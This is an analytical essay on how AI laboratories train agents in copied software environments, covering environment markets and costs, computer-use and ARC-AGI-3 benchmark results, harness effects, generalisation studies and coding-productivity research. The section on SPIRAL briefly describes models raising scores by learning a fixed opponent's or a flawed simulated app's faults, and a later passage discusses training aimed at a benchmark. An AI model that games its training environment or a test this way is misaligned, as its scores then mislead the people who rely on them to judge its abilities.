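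He expects computer use to improve a great deal once AI models can write accurate clones. Wang and colleagues' 94 applications are an early example. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further in *SoftwareGym*, using AI to generate varied programs with different interfaces. They argue that connecting real desktop applications takes so much work that models train on only a few and may learn the quirks of those few.

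### Who builds the copies and what they cost

Çelebi (2025) reported in *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all investing in simulated workspaces by September 2025. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell environments, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to supply mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too. According to the news site ForkLog, Turing has built more than 1,000, including copies of Airbnb and Excel.

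Laboratories also build their own copies, which avoids paying a supplier's margin and keeps their priorities secret. Some software companies probably help them. Barber and Denain mention partnerships between Anthropic and Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and between OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, though the terms are private. Google needs copies less because it already owns widely used office programs such as Sheets and Docs.

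Most published prices come from interviews or analysts' estimates, and many of the people interviewed sell environments.

| Item | Price | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel, analysts |
| High-quality copy of a product like Slack | about $300,000 | one person interviewed by Barber and Denain |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | several interviewees, including sellers |
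| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price | two founders of environment companies |

Sales of simulated software seem to be growing fast. Fleet, which sells copies of programs such as Salesforce and Excel, went from $1 million in annualised revenue late in 2025 to more than $60 million in 2026, according to one unnamed person quoted by The Information. Fleet calculates annualised revenue by multiplying a single quarter by four, so one large contract could account for much of the 2026 figure. Investors in another supplier, Bespoke Labs, include the firm Wing VC and people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

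Laboratory budgets are harder to estimate. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to develop ChatGPT Agent, which operates a browser. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million, and the company can reuse them for later models.

Published figures for Anthropic's spending on environments differ widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates Anthropic's purchases for coding and computer use at tens of millions of dollars a year. The figures may not conflict, since the larger one is a budget under discussion rather than money spent, and it may cover more kinds of work. Wing VC also has a stake in the market it describes.

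Even $1 billion would be small beside spending on computing. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's computing budget for research and development in 2026 at around $19 billion. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives an estimate for a single task. It assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

Using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400. Mechanize, which sells environments, uses this sum to argue that laboratories should pay more for good tasks. The $15 token price is an assumption, and a laboratory running its own model may pay much less. If the estimate is roughly right, though, the computing costs at least as much as the typical task.

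These amounts weaken Patel's inference a little further. A reusable copy of a browser or spreadsheet is a minor purchase for a company that spends billions on computing, so the company can justify buying one without a strong view about on-the-job learning. Whether the training is worth its price is a separate question.

The market began with mathematics and programming, and Barber and Denain found that office tasks, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, were a major area of growth. Wang and colleagues used O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and Anthropic's data on how people use AI to choose which web applications to imitate. Kourabi and Patel list commercial environments for chip design, tax and medical records, and say that spending on photography, music and design has also risen. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're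 Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, the chief executive of Mercor, describes a legal environment that his company built with lawyers from leading firms.

A few suppliers will also train a model on one company's own tasks, though this is far from a routine purchase. Kourabi and Patel describe start-ups that do this with small open models, often Qwen, for jobs such as creating and closing support tickets. OpenAI offers a similar service, but Kourabi and Patel believe it is unstable and too expensive for most customers. Patel said employers don't need this kind of training loop for each small part of a job when people do the work.

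### Scores on short tasks and long ones

Researchers have mostly measured progress with OSWorld, a 2024 test with 369 tasks, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes each task as an instruction, a saved state of a virtual machine and a script that inspects the final state, which are also the parts of a training task. The typical task takes a person about two minutes.

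In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that scores on OSWorld had risen from "maybe 15%" in late 2024, when Anthropic first released a model that could use a computer, to 65–70%. He was speaking from memory, but his figures fit with *OSUniverse* (2025), a paper from May of that year, which gives the best reported result as 38.1%. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised edition of the test. Several developers now report scores above the human level on that edition, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026). The change of edition may account for some of the rise, but Patel's complaint about slow progress no longer holds for short tasks.

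*OSWorld 2.0* has 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim in an old web portal. It has to follow a written guide, match receipts in a mailbox to bank charges, and find employee details in an earlier claim. Partway through, a new email changes what the agent should do, and it can settle one inconsistency only by asking the user. The testers run their own copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, and award credit at an average of 27 checkpoints per task.

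Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the June results, but it fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks and earned an average of 54.8% of the available credit. It cost about $72 per task to run, or roughly $350 per completed task. In the team's comparison by task length, no model completed any of the longest tasks, which take a person more than 163 minutes.

The team found that the models were generally competent at clicking, typing and coding. They failed because they forgot stated constraints, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check the result. They did worst when they had to work out or keep track of information that wasn't in the instruction. More practice with Excel's menus would do little to fix these failures, but longer exercises with incoming messages might help.

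In September 2026, OpenAI reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for its new model GPT-6 Astra. That figure is a partial score, so the number to set beside it is 54.8%, not 20.6%. If B is the share of tasks that a model completes and m is its average credit on the rest, its partial score P is

P = B + (1 − B) m

For Claude Opus 4.8, this gives an average score of about 43% on unfinished tasks. If GPT-6 Astra had the same average, it would have completed about 52% of the tasks. If it averaged 60% on unfinished tasks, it would have completed about 32%. We can't tell from the partial score alone which is right. In June, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had almost equal partial scores, 48.9% and 49.5%, but completed 18.2% and 13.0% of the tasks.

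Comparisons also depend on which tasks a team ran. *RSIAgent* (2026), for example, uses a version of the test released in August and reports results only for the 82 tasks that work offline. It also counts one task as zero because the task's set-up failed.

### Targeted practice or better models

Wang and colleagues started from finished models and added only computer-use training. They first had the models imitate 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, another Anthropic model. Imitation alone left the smaller model's score on OSWorld-Verified close to its original 54.5%. Reinforcement learning on about 11,000 tasks then raised that score to 62.1%, and raised the larger model's from 62.2% to 72.6%. In separate runs with about 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, the largest set produced the highest score.

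In this experiment, the smaller model with practice therefore matched the larger one without it, although the larger one has roughly ten times as many weights. But the large runs were done only once each. Tianbao Xie, a member of the team, had also led the work on OSWorld, so the exercises may resemble that test more than an outsider's would. Both models also gained a few points on a browser test with websites they had not practised on, so the benefit extended beyond the copies.

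During practice, the models also began to combine predictable actions, such as opening the File menu, choosing Export and selecting PDF, into a single step. Nobody had designed this habit, which shortened their attempts by 33–45%. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the limit on steps per task, since attempts that ran out of steps scored worse.

A model can also improve its computer-use score by getting better at programming, without practising in any copied application. In the *OSWorld 2.0* runs, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, file operations and direct requests to services, and comparatively little on the visible interface. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI built its main models from o1 to the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and that the gains over those 18 months came from post-training. If so, the gains did not come from bigger pre-training runs, but practice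 with office software may not explain all of them, because the post-training also included a great deal of mathematics and code.

Outsiders can't tell how much of a model's skill at computer use comes from RL and how much from other training. The laboratories don't disclose how much of their training goes to computer use, and even the suppliers of environments often don't know what laboratories do with them. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers use environments for RL and how much to generate examples for imitation. Kourabi and Patel add that laboratories save old attempts and use them in the mid-training of later models. A new model may therefore have learned from years of office practice before its own RL begins, and comparing its scores before and after RL would then understate what the practice contributed. To measure the full effect, a laboratory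 would have to train the same model twice, once without any data from computer-use practice, and publish both scores.

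## Whether trained skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks

A laboratory that trains its model on a hundred copied websites may teach it to use only those sites or to use websites in general. Amodei says the aim is general ability. He told Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization" from tasks with a checkable result to tasks without one, though he gave no figures. He still had doubts about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. In the bad case, he said, models will master all verifiable tasks but only some of the others.

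In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that RL generalises broadly even now. He argues that laboratories have had more than a year of heavy RL in which to demonstrate this, and that Amodei kept falling back on his comparison with GPT-2 in the interview. Reed thinks models become good at whatever they practise, one area at a time. For example, a model can write persuasive strategy advice for the card game Dominion because the web is full of it, but writing advice is not practice at winning, and Reed rates Anthropic's Claude as a mediocre player. He thinks most jobs resemble Dominion, because the available text describes the work without recording the steps.

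When Reed wrote in May 2026, some experiments on small models were already public. The most striking results on large models came over the following months.

### Practice at games, tests in mathematics

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained five small open models with RL on only simple two-player games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (poker with a three-card deck) and a short negotiation. It then tested the models on eight sets of academic questions, six in mathematics and two covering science and other subjects.

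Each model played against itself. One side's win is the other side's loss, so a program can score every game without a human expert. Because both sides improve together, the model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of its games against a slightly earlier version of itself throughout training. Its results therefore always varied, which gave it something to learn from.

The team adapted the advantage formula to this arrangement. Instead of subtracting the average score of a group of attempts, they kept a running average b for each game G and each seat p, because whoever moves first in noughts and crosses wins more often:

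b(G,p) ← α b(G,p) + (1 − α) R(p)

A(G,p) = R(p) − b(G,p)

R(p) is the result for that seat, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. Without this adjustment, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning before it moved, and its average on the academic questions fell from 44% to 40%.

The team also trained copies of each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table gives average scores on the eight question sets, in percent.

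| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play | Gain from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | +10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | +10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | +1.4 |

The game training included no mathematics, so the gains are real transfer. But the three large gains were in base models, which have not been through post-training, and the two models that had been through it gained very little. The most likely explanation is that a base model knows more mathematics than it shows, and that almost any RL that rewards careful reasoning will bring some of it out. The team's results on games fit this, because self-play improved the base model about as much as normal post-training would. Self-play on three games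 raised its average win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash over six games from 18.7% to 59.5%, while an ordinary instruction-tuned model, included for comparison, won 57.6%.

How much the training carried over depended on the opponent. Playing against an opponent that moved at random ruined the model's reasoning. When the model trained against a fixed opponent, a small Gemini model, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its academic scores improved less than with self-play. Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that it was learning that opponent's weaknesses. A lab that trains a model in a copy of Slack faces the same risk if the copy always fails in the same way, because the model can raise its score by learning the copy's faults.

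Transfer between the games themselves is harder to interpret. The team trained one specialist per game and had the specialists play each other at games none of them had practised. At Pig Dice, where players decide when to stop rolling, the poker specialist won 91.7% of its games and the negotiation specialist won 1.1%. But the negotiation specialist could evidently play Pig Dice, since it beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 98.6% of the time. Its low win rate shows that it was worse than the other two specialists, which doesn't mean that its negotiation practice completely failed to carry over.

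Trained skills also carried over in other experiments. The team cites ViGaL, also from 2025, in which RL on visual games improved a model's mathematics. Wang and colleagues' computer-use models gained a few points on websites they had never practised on. These experiments all used small models, mostly on subjects that pre-training had already covered well. They don't show whether a model that has practised closing retailers' books would do better with a charity's, let alone with a legal contract.

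### Games that come without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests the laboratories' own models on tasks that are meant to be new to them. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the researcher François Chollet, released it in March 2026. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes each task as a small video game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a square. The game doesn't change between moves. The prompt tells the model to win the game but not what counts as winning, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting.

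The designers ruled out numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that the games would rely only on knowledge nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and can block one another. They also required each game to differ from the others. In one check, they considered two games probably too alike if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions.

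ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, of which 25 are public and 110 are private. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of them finished. So the claim that humans can solve all of ARC-AGI-3 does not mean that a typical person would.

The score measures how many actions the player needs compared with people. If the human baseline for level l is hₗ actions (roughly the median among testers who finished it) and the AI system takes aₗ, its score for the level is

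Sₗ = min(1.15, (hₗ / aₗ)²)

and a level it doesn't finish scores zero. If people need 10 actions and the model needs 100, it earns (10/100)², or 1%. Thinking and internal calculation are free. Later levels count for more, so the score for a game with n levels, of which the model finishes the first k, is

E = min( (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + … + n) )

Suppose a game has five levels, so the weights add to 15. People need 10, 20 and 30 actions for the first three levels. A model takes 10, 40 and 30, then gets stuck on the fourth. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 1, and its game score is (1 + 0.5 + 3) / 15, or 30%. A model that finished all five levels but needed twice as many actions as people would get only 25%. The first term in the formula caps the score at the weighted share of levels finished, here 6/15, so a model can't make up for unfinished levels by using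 very few actions on easy ones.

In the foundation's figures at release, as revised in April, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest with 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% for Anthropic's next major model. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The newest results, from December, are in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, again with a provider's adapter.

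### How much the harness contributes

The 62.7% and 99.9% results come from the same model weights. Under the Standard harness, the model sees a record of its moves and any short notes it chose to keep. The harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action, and drops the oldest part of the record when it exceeds 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next, and the model summarizes the conversation when it grows too long.

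OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown the effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Turning on both settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it generated to a sixth. Under the official harness, the model had access to its past moves but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every move. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

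Memory within the game affected GPT-6 Astra's scores more than reasoning effort did. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% under the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% under the Provider Adapter. With the adapter, it did almost as well with reasoning set to "none" as at the maximum. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800, compared with $26,100 for the best Standard run. That adapter run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, while a human tester cost less than $18.

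Comparing scores across the two harnesses can exaggerate the speed of progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that many reports, including one of the site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, the rise was still large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

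Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can switch on and rejects harnesses built for the benchmark, according to the news site The Decoder. The foundation had reason to be strict, because the harnesses it tested before the release carried over to unfamiliar games no better than a narrowly trained skill would. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then ran them on games the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0.0% either way.

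The format in which models receive the game may also have held down the early scores. The official harness sends each frame as text. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one public game as a raw table of numbers, and it took 200 to 300 actions without finishing. With a picture of the same board it needed 12 to 24 actions, and with a picture, a written breakdown of the scene and permission to write programs it needed 6. People need about 10. He ran each condition only once, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. The foundation, however, takes its 97.1% result as proof that perception was not the obstacle. Both could be right about different games. Either way, the models of March were probably better at learning new games than the 0.50% score implies, and some of the rise since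 then reflects better conditions for showing that ability.

### Whether the models had practised similar games

Scores on the Standard harness alone rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months, so better test conditions cannot explain the whole gain. Laboratories could have produced part of it by building thousands of similar games and training on them. Anthropic has not explained the jump in Claude Opus 5's score, but The Decoder considers specially labelled data and reinforcement learning plausible causes.

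The foundation believes that something similar happened to the two earlier tests in the series, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which are static puzzles whose rules must be inferred from a few examples. The puzzles represent colours as digits. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. Those are the right colours, but the prompt had not mentioned them, so the model must have seen a lot of ARC material in training. *ARC-AGI-3* also describes how a laboratory could do this deliberately, by having a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them and check the answers, then training on the successful reasoning and repeating the cycle millions of times.

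Keeping the games private stops a model from memorising them, but it can still learn how such games tend to work, for example that the first level is a tutorial, that a shrinking bar is probably a move counter, and that it helps to try every key once. An open competition that runs alongside the official tests gives an idea of how much such preparation helps. Contestants may prepare for ARC-AGI-3 as specifically as they like, but they must use open models and run them offline on a single graphics card, with nine hours to play games they have never seen. The leader in June was Tufa Labs, with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python (ARC Prize, 2026). Banwait gives that system's score as 1.21 and reports 16.53 for his own in the autumn, though his table shows that the two systems run different models, so the gain isn't due to his methods alone. By December, according to Faisal,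 Tufa Labs had won the competition with 72.56%. If small models can improve that much in half a year with the benchmark as their target, a large laboratory could have done the same.

Scores on successive versions of the test also give some support to Reed's view that models acquire skills piecemeal. In ARC Prize's July results, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% and 90.4% on the first two versions but only 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3. Chollet designed the series to measure one ability, learning something new from little experience. If models had that ability in general, a change of format should not have lowered their scores so much. Part of the drop may again be due to the harness.

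Even if practice on similar games explains most of the rise, Astra still learned quickly within a session. Under the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Each game's rules were new, so it had to discover them from those few moves, which it did partly by inventing a shorthand to record objects, controls and unfinished plans. When it had access to a programming sandbox, it also wrote programs for a maze game with guards, first one for navigation, then a second for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols.

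If a model trained on the books of fifty simulated companies could pick up the habits of the fifty-first as quickly as a good new accountant, few finance directors would care that it had not learned accounting from scratch. But ARC Prize's games respond to each move at once and always in the same way, whereas in accounting nobody may notice a wrong freight estimate until the haulier's bill arrives. ARC Prize itself points out that its games are closed-ended and far simpler than the real world, and it does not claim that Astra amounts to AGI.

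The results would be stronger evidence if laboratories disclosed how much game-like material they train on. If they don't, researchers could test existing models, without further training, on tasks that require the same kind of exploration in a form the laboratories had no reason to expect. The first scores would be more informative than later ones, provided the harness let the models keep their reasoning.

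### From short sessions to long ones

Amodei remarked that quality may drop when a laboratory serves a model at longer contexts than it was trained on. In a later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel cited this as evidence against strong generalisation, taking it as a sign that RL on short tasks doesn't necessarily make a model good at long ones.

Training at short lengths has an ordinary explanation, which is cost. While a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token, and Patel's own essay puts the amount at 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. A million tokens would take up

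320 kB × 1,000,000 = 320 GB

which is more than three times the memory of the graphics card in the ARC competition. Longer sessions also mean fewer attempts for the same computing power, as Patel himself suggested to Amodei. A laboratory could therefore train at short lengths even if it expected skills to transfer perfectly well.

The remark is also ambiguous. A model might do badly in a very long context because it has trouble finding the relevant line among a million tokens, or because it never learned to keep a plan going for a week. Only the second would be the kind of failure Patel has in mind, and engineers can often work around the first. When GPT-5.6 Sol compacted its history instead of losing the oldest part, it could keep playing for a long time within a 175,000-token window. Its score rose, but OpenAI also changed how the harness treated private reasoning in the same experiment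 and gives no separate figure for compaction.

The results on long office tasks fit Patel's reading somewhat better, since the models in *OSWorld 2.0* failed mostly by losing track of constraints and messages. Training on short exercises may cause such failures. Testing this would require comparing models that differ only in the length of their training exercises.

### The price of more reinforcement learning

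If skills transfer only a little, reaching general ability by training on more and more tasks may be too expensive. Toby Ord estimates that matching the gain of one GPT generation by scaling up RL alone would take roughly a million times as much RL computing. An RL stage that costs $10 million today would then cost $10 trillion, which no company can pay.

In the formula from the discussion of Patel's argument, S = a + b log₁₀ C, adding an amount ΔC to the training a model has already had raises its score by

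ΔS = b log₁₀(1 + ΔC / C)

Doubling C adds 0.30b, while increasing it by 1% adds 0.004b, so the same amount of extra practice helps a model a lot if it has had little practice and hardly at all if it has had a great deal. The *SPIRAL* results follow this pattern. Every model in the main experiment could train for up to 400 steps of 128 samples each, or about 51,000 samples. The base models gained 8 to 10 points, while the model that had already learned to reason gained 1.4. However, five models are too few to fit a curve, and the model that gained 1.4 points also started much closer to the top of the scale.

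Since Ord made his estimate, scores have risen faster than it might have led readers to expect. The best Standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 62.7% between March and September 2026, and no laboratory can have multiplied its RL computing by a million in that time. The rise is still consistent with the estimate, which covers only the effect of more computing when methods stay the same. Laboratories can also use better training tasks, better pre-trained models and more efficient algorithms, and they have not published how much each contributed.

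The scoring rule also exaggerates the jump. A model that needs four times as many actions as people gets about 6% for a level, one that needs twice as many gets 25%, and one that needs the same number gets 100%. An official run stops once the model has used five times the human number, so a slower model gets nothing. Steady improvement could therefore look like a sudden breakthrough, but this only partly explains the jump. ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to fail to grasp a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

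To check Ord's figure properly, a laboratory would have to train one model with several amounts of RL, each ten times the last, and measure it on tasks unlike those in training. Amodei has described regular gains from increasing RL on contests and other tasks that Anthropic trains on, but he gave no numbers for unfamiliar tasks, which are the ones that bear on generalisation.

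## Software engineering, where models became useful first

Programming is the best evidence that a model can be useful to a company without first spending months there. Amodei says users seldom complain that a coding agent is new to their codebase (a program's complete source code). But if Patel is right that few other jobs have a written record like this, success at programming is a poor guide to how well models will do at accountancy or video editing.

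### What a codebase records

Developers keep source files and a history of every change in a repository. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual routine. A developer bundles related edits into a commit with a short description. When the work is ready, the developer opens a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the main version. The team occasionally packages the result as a release. Developers use an issue tracker to discuss what needs doing and agree who will do it.

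A new developer can therefore look up much of what a new accountant would have to ask a colleague. A program that estimated the freight costs in the earlier example would give wrong figures unless somebody had written the haulier's two-week delay into it, whereas an accounts department can run for years on a rule that only one person remembers. Code records the reasons for its rules less reliably, though. A delay of 14 days in a file might be a contract term, an observation or a guess.

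A model can read a whole codebase into its context window only if the codebase is small. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that had about 6.5 million lines of code by 2026. At roughly ten tokens per line, that is 65 million tokens, or 65 times the million-token window that Amodei had in mind. An agent there has to search for the relevant files, and it may miss one.

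### How much faster developers work

Patel doubted Amodei's account partly because of a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, ran it in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers. Each developer listed real tasks from a large open-source project they had worked on for years, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks allowed AI. Most developers chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the developers expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had sped them up by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

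Those models are long out of date, and METR has tried to update the result. In a February 2026 post, METR (2026) described a second trial with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR therefore considers the estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup.

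People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff, who knew about the gap between belief and measurement in the first trial, gave the lowest figures of any group. A METR researcher compared how long seven colleagues took to do tasks with Claude Code to a language model's estimate of how long the tasks would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13, which METR (2026) treats as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

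He et al. studied a mid-sized business software company using records from before and after AI arrived. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year, and the company paid for AI tools without limits. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 before the order to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

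Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using the tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is a 46% gain. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give gains of roughly 14% and 18%, and the second could be due to chance. The researchers think these methods count some of AI's effect as change that would have happened anyway. The developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

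Demirer and colleagues asked how much of the additional code reaches users. They combined public activity by more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's records of who used AI tools. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

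| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Patel asked Amodei where the "renaissance of software" was. Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they checked, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The data leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

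Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by human bottlenecks. Each stage combines what the previous stage produced, X, with human effort, H, such as reviewing. How easily one can replace the other is the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25, a low value. In the standard formula, output Y is then

Y = (a X⁻³ + (1 − a) H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where a is the weight of X. Suppose the two have equal weight and human effort stays the same. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and no amount of additional code can raise it by more than 26%.

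### Why programming came first

Models may have become useful in programming first because the context a task needs is written down, because attempts are easy to repeat and check, or because AI laboratories trained models most on programming.

He and colleagues found that AI raised a developer's pull requests by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. If written context were the main reason models became useful first in software, the gain should have been larger in the older repositories, which have a longer written history. But more of the reasoning behind old code has also been lost as the people who knew it left. The difference may equally be due to programming language, because the company's old core is in Ruby and its newer services are in TypeScript, Python and Go.

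Other results fit Patel's view of the codebase better. Demirer and colleagues saw larger gains among less active developers, and He and colleagues saw the largest among managers, whose pull requests rose by about 86%. Both groups probably know the current code less well than full-time engineers, so a model that can look things up helps them more. However, the same increase is a larger percentage of a small starting number, and He and colleagues studied only 42 managers.

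A better-supported explanation is that code is easy to check. A developer can try a change on a branch (a separate version of the code), run the tests, and abandon the branch if they fail. The team can also reverse a change after merging it. This made code convenient for RL, and it makes a model's mistakes tolerable in daily use. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Reversals and follow-up fixes did not become more common relative to the amount of code. The company could accept a lot of code that nobody had read closely, though He and colleagues warn that their measures miss outages and code that will be hard to maintain.

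The shrinking gains at later stages fit this too. A test can show whether a function works, but not whether a feature is worth releasing. Accounting falls in between, since a program can check only some of the results immediately.

There is also evidence that training mattered. By Amodei's account, RL was applied to code before most other work, and Demirer and colleagues report that the gains from AI tools follow the launches of major models. A study by He and colleagues did not confirm this, because a made-up launch they added to their analysis, dated August 2025, appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

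In their data, developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, and most of the remaining gain came as they used it more. Better models probably account for some of this. But developers also had months to learn which tasks to hand over and how to describe them, so they may have done some of the on-the-job learning that the model could not. The data show only an association, and productive developers may simply use the tools more.

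The three explanations are hard to separate. Laboratories trained models on code partly because programs can score it and partly because developers had already published so much of it. Automatic checking seems the most important, since it made the training possible, while the written record helps explain why an agent needs so little time to become useful at a new company. Researchers could measure the value of that record by giving a model the same tasks in two copies of a repository, one with the comments, commit descriptions and issue discussions removed.

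### How much AI speeds up AI research

Building AI models involves writing software, so better coding tools help AI laboratories build the next model. In February 2026, Amodei estimated the overall speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. Patel asked why the lead still changed hands every few months instead of staying with the company that had the best coding model. Amodei answered that the effect had only just become large enough to matter, and that competitors also used Anthropic's models.

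Anthropic's own figures since then are hard to interpret. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Amodei has called the share of lines a very weak criterion, and Patel noted that compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, already write all the lines a computer runs. Anthropic reported a more relevant figure in its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, which said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

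A researcher at METR tried to work out the gain from the volume of code alone. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. The METR (2026) post treats research as a mix of coding, with weight β, and everything else. If AI makes coding g times as fast, a researcher's total output rises by

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

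where σ measures how easily coding can replace other work. The growth in code is M = g^σ / U^(σ−1). When σ is close to 1, these reduce to U = 8^β, so researchers become at least twice as productive if coding has a weight of at least a third.

The author concludes that the gain is above 2, though some colleagues disagree. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for software production, which is one reason for caution. With that value and a weight of a third, U falls only to about 1.7, but AI would have had to make coding roughly 800 times as fast, which is hard to believe. More likely, some of the additional code is worth less than the code people used to write.

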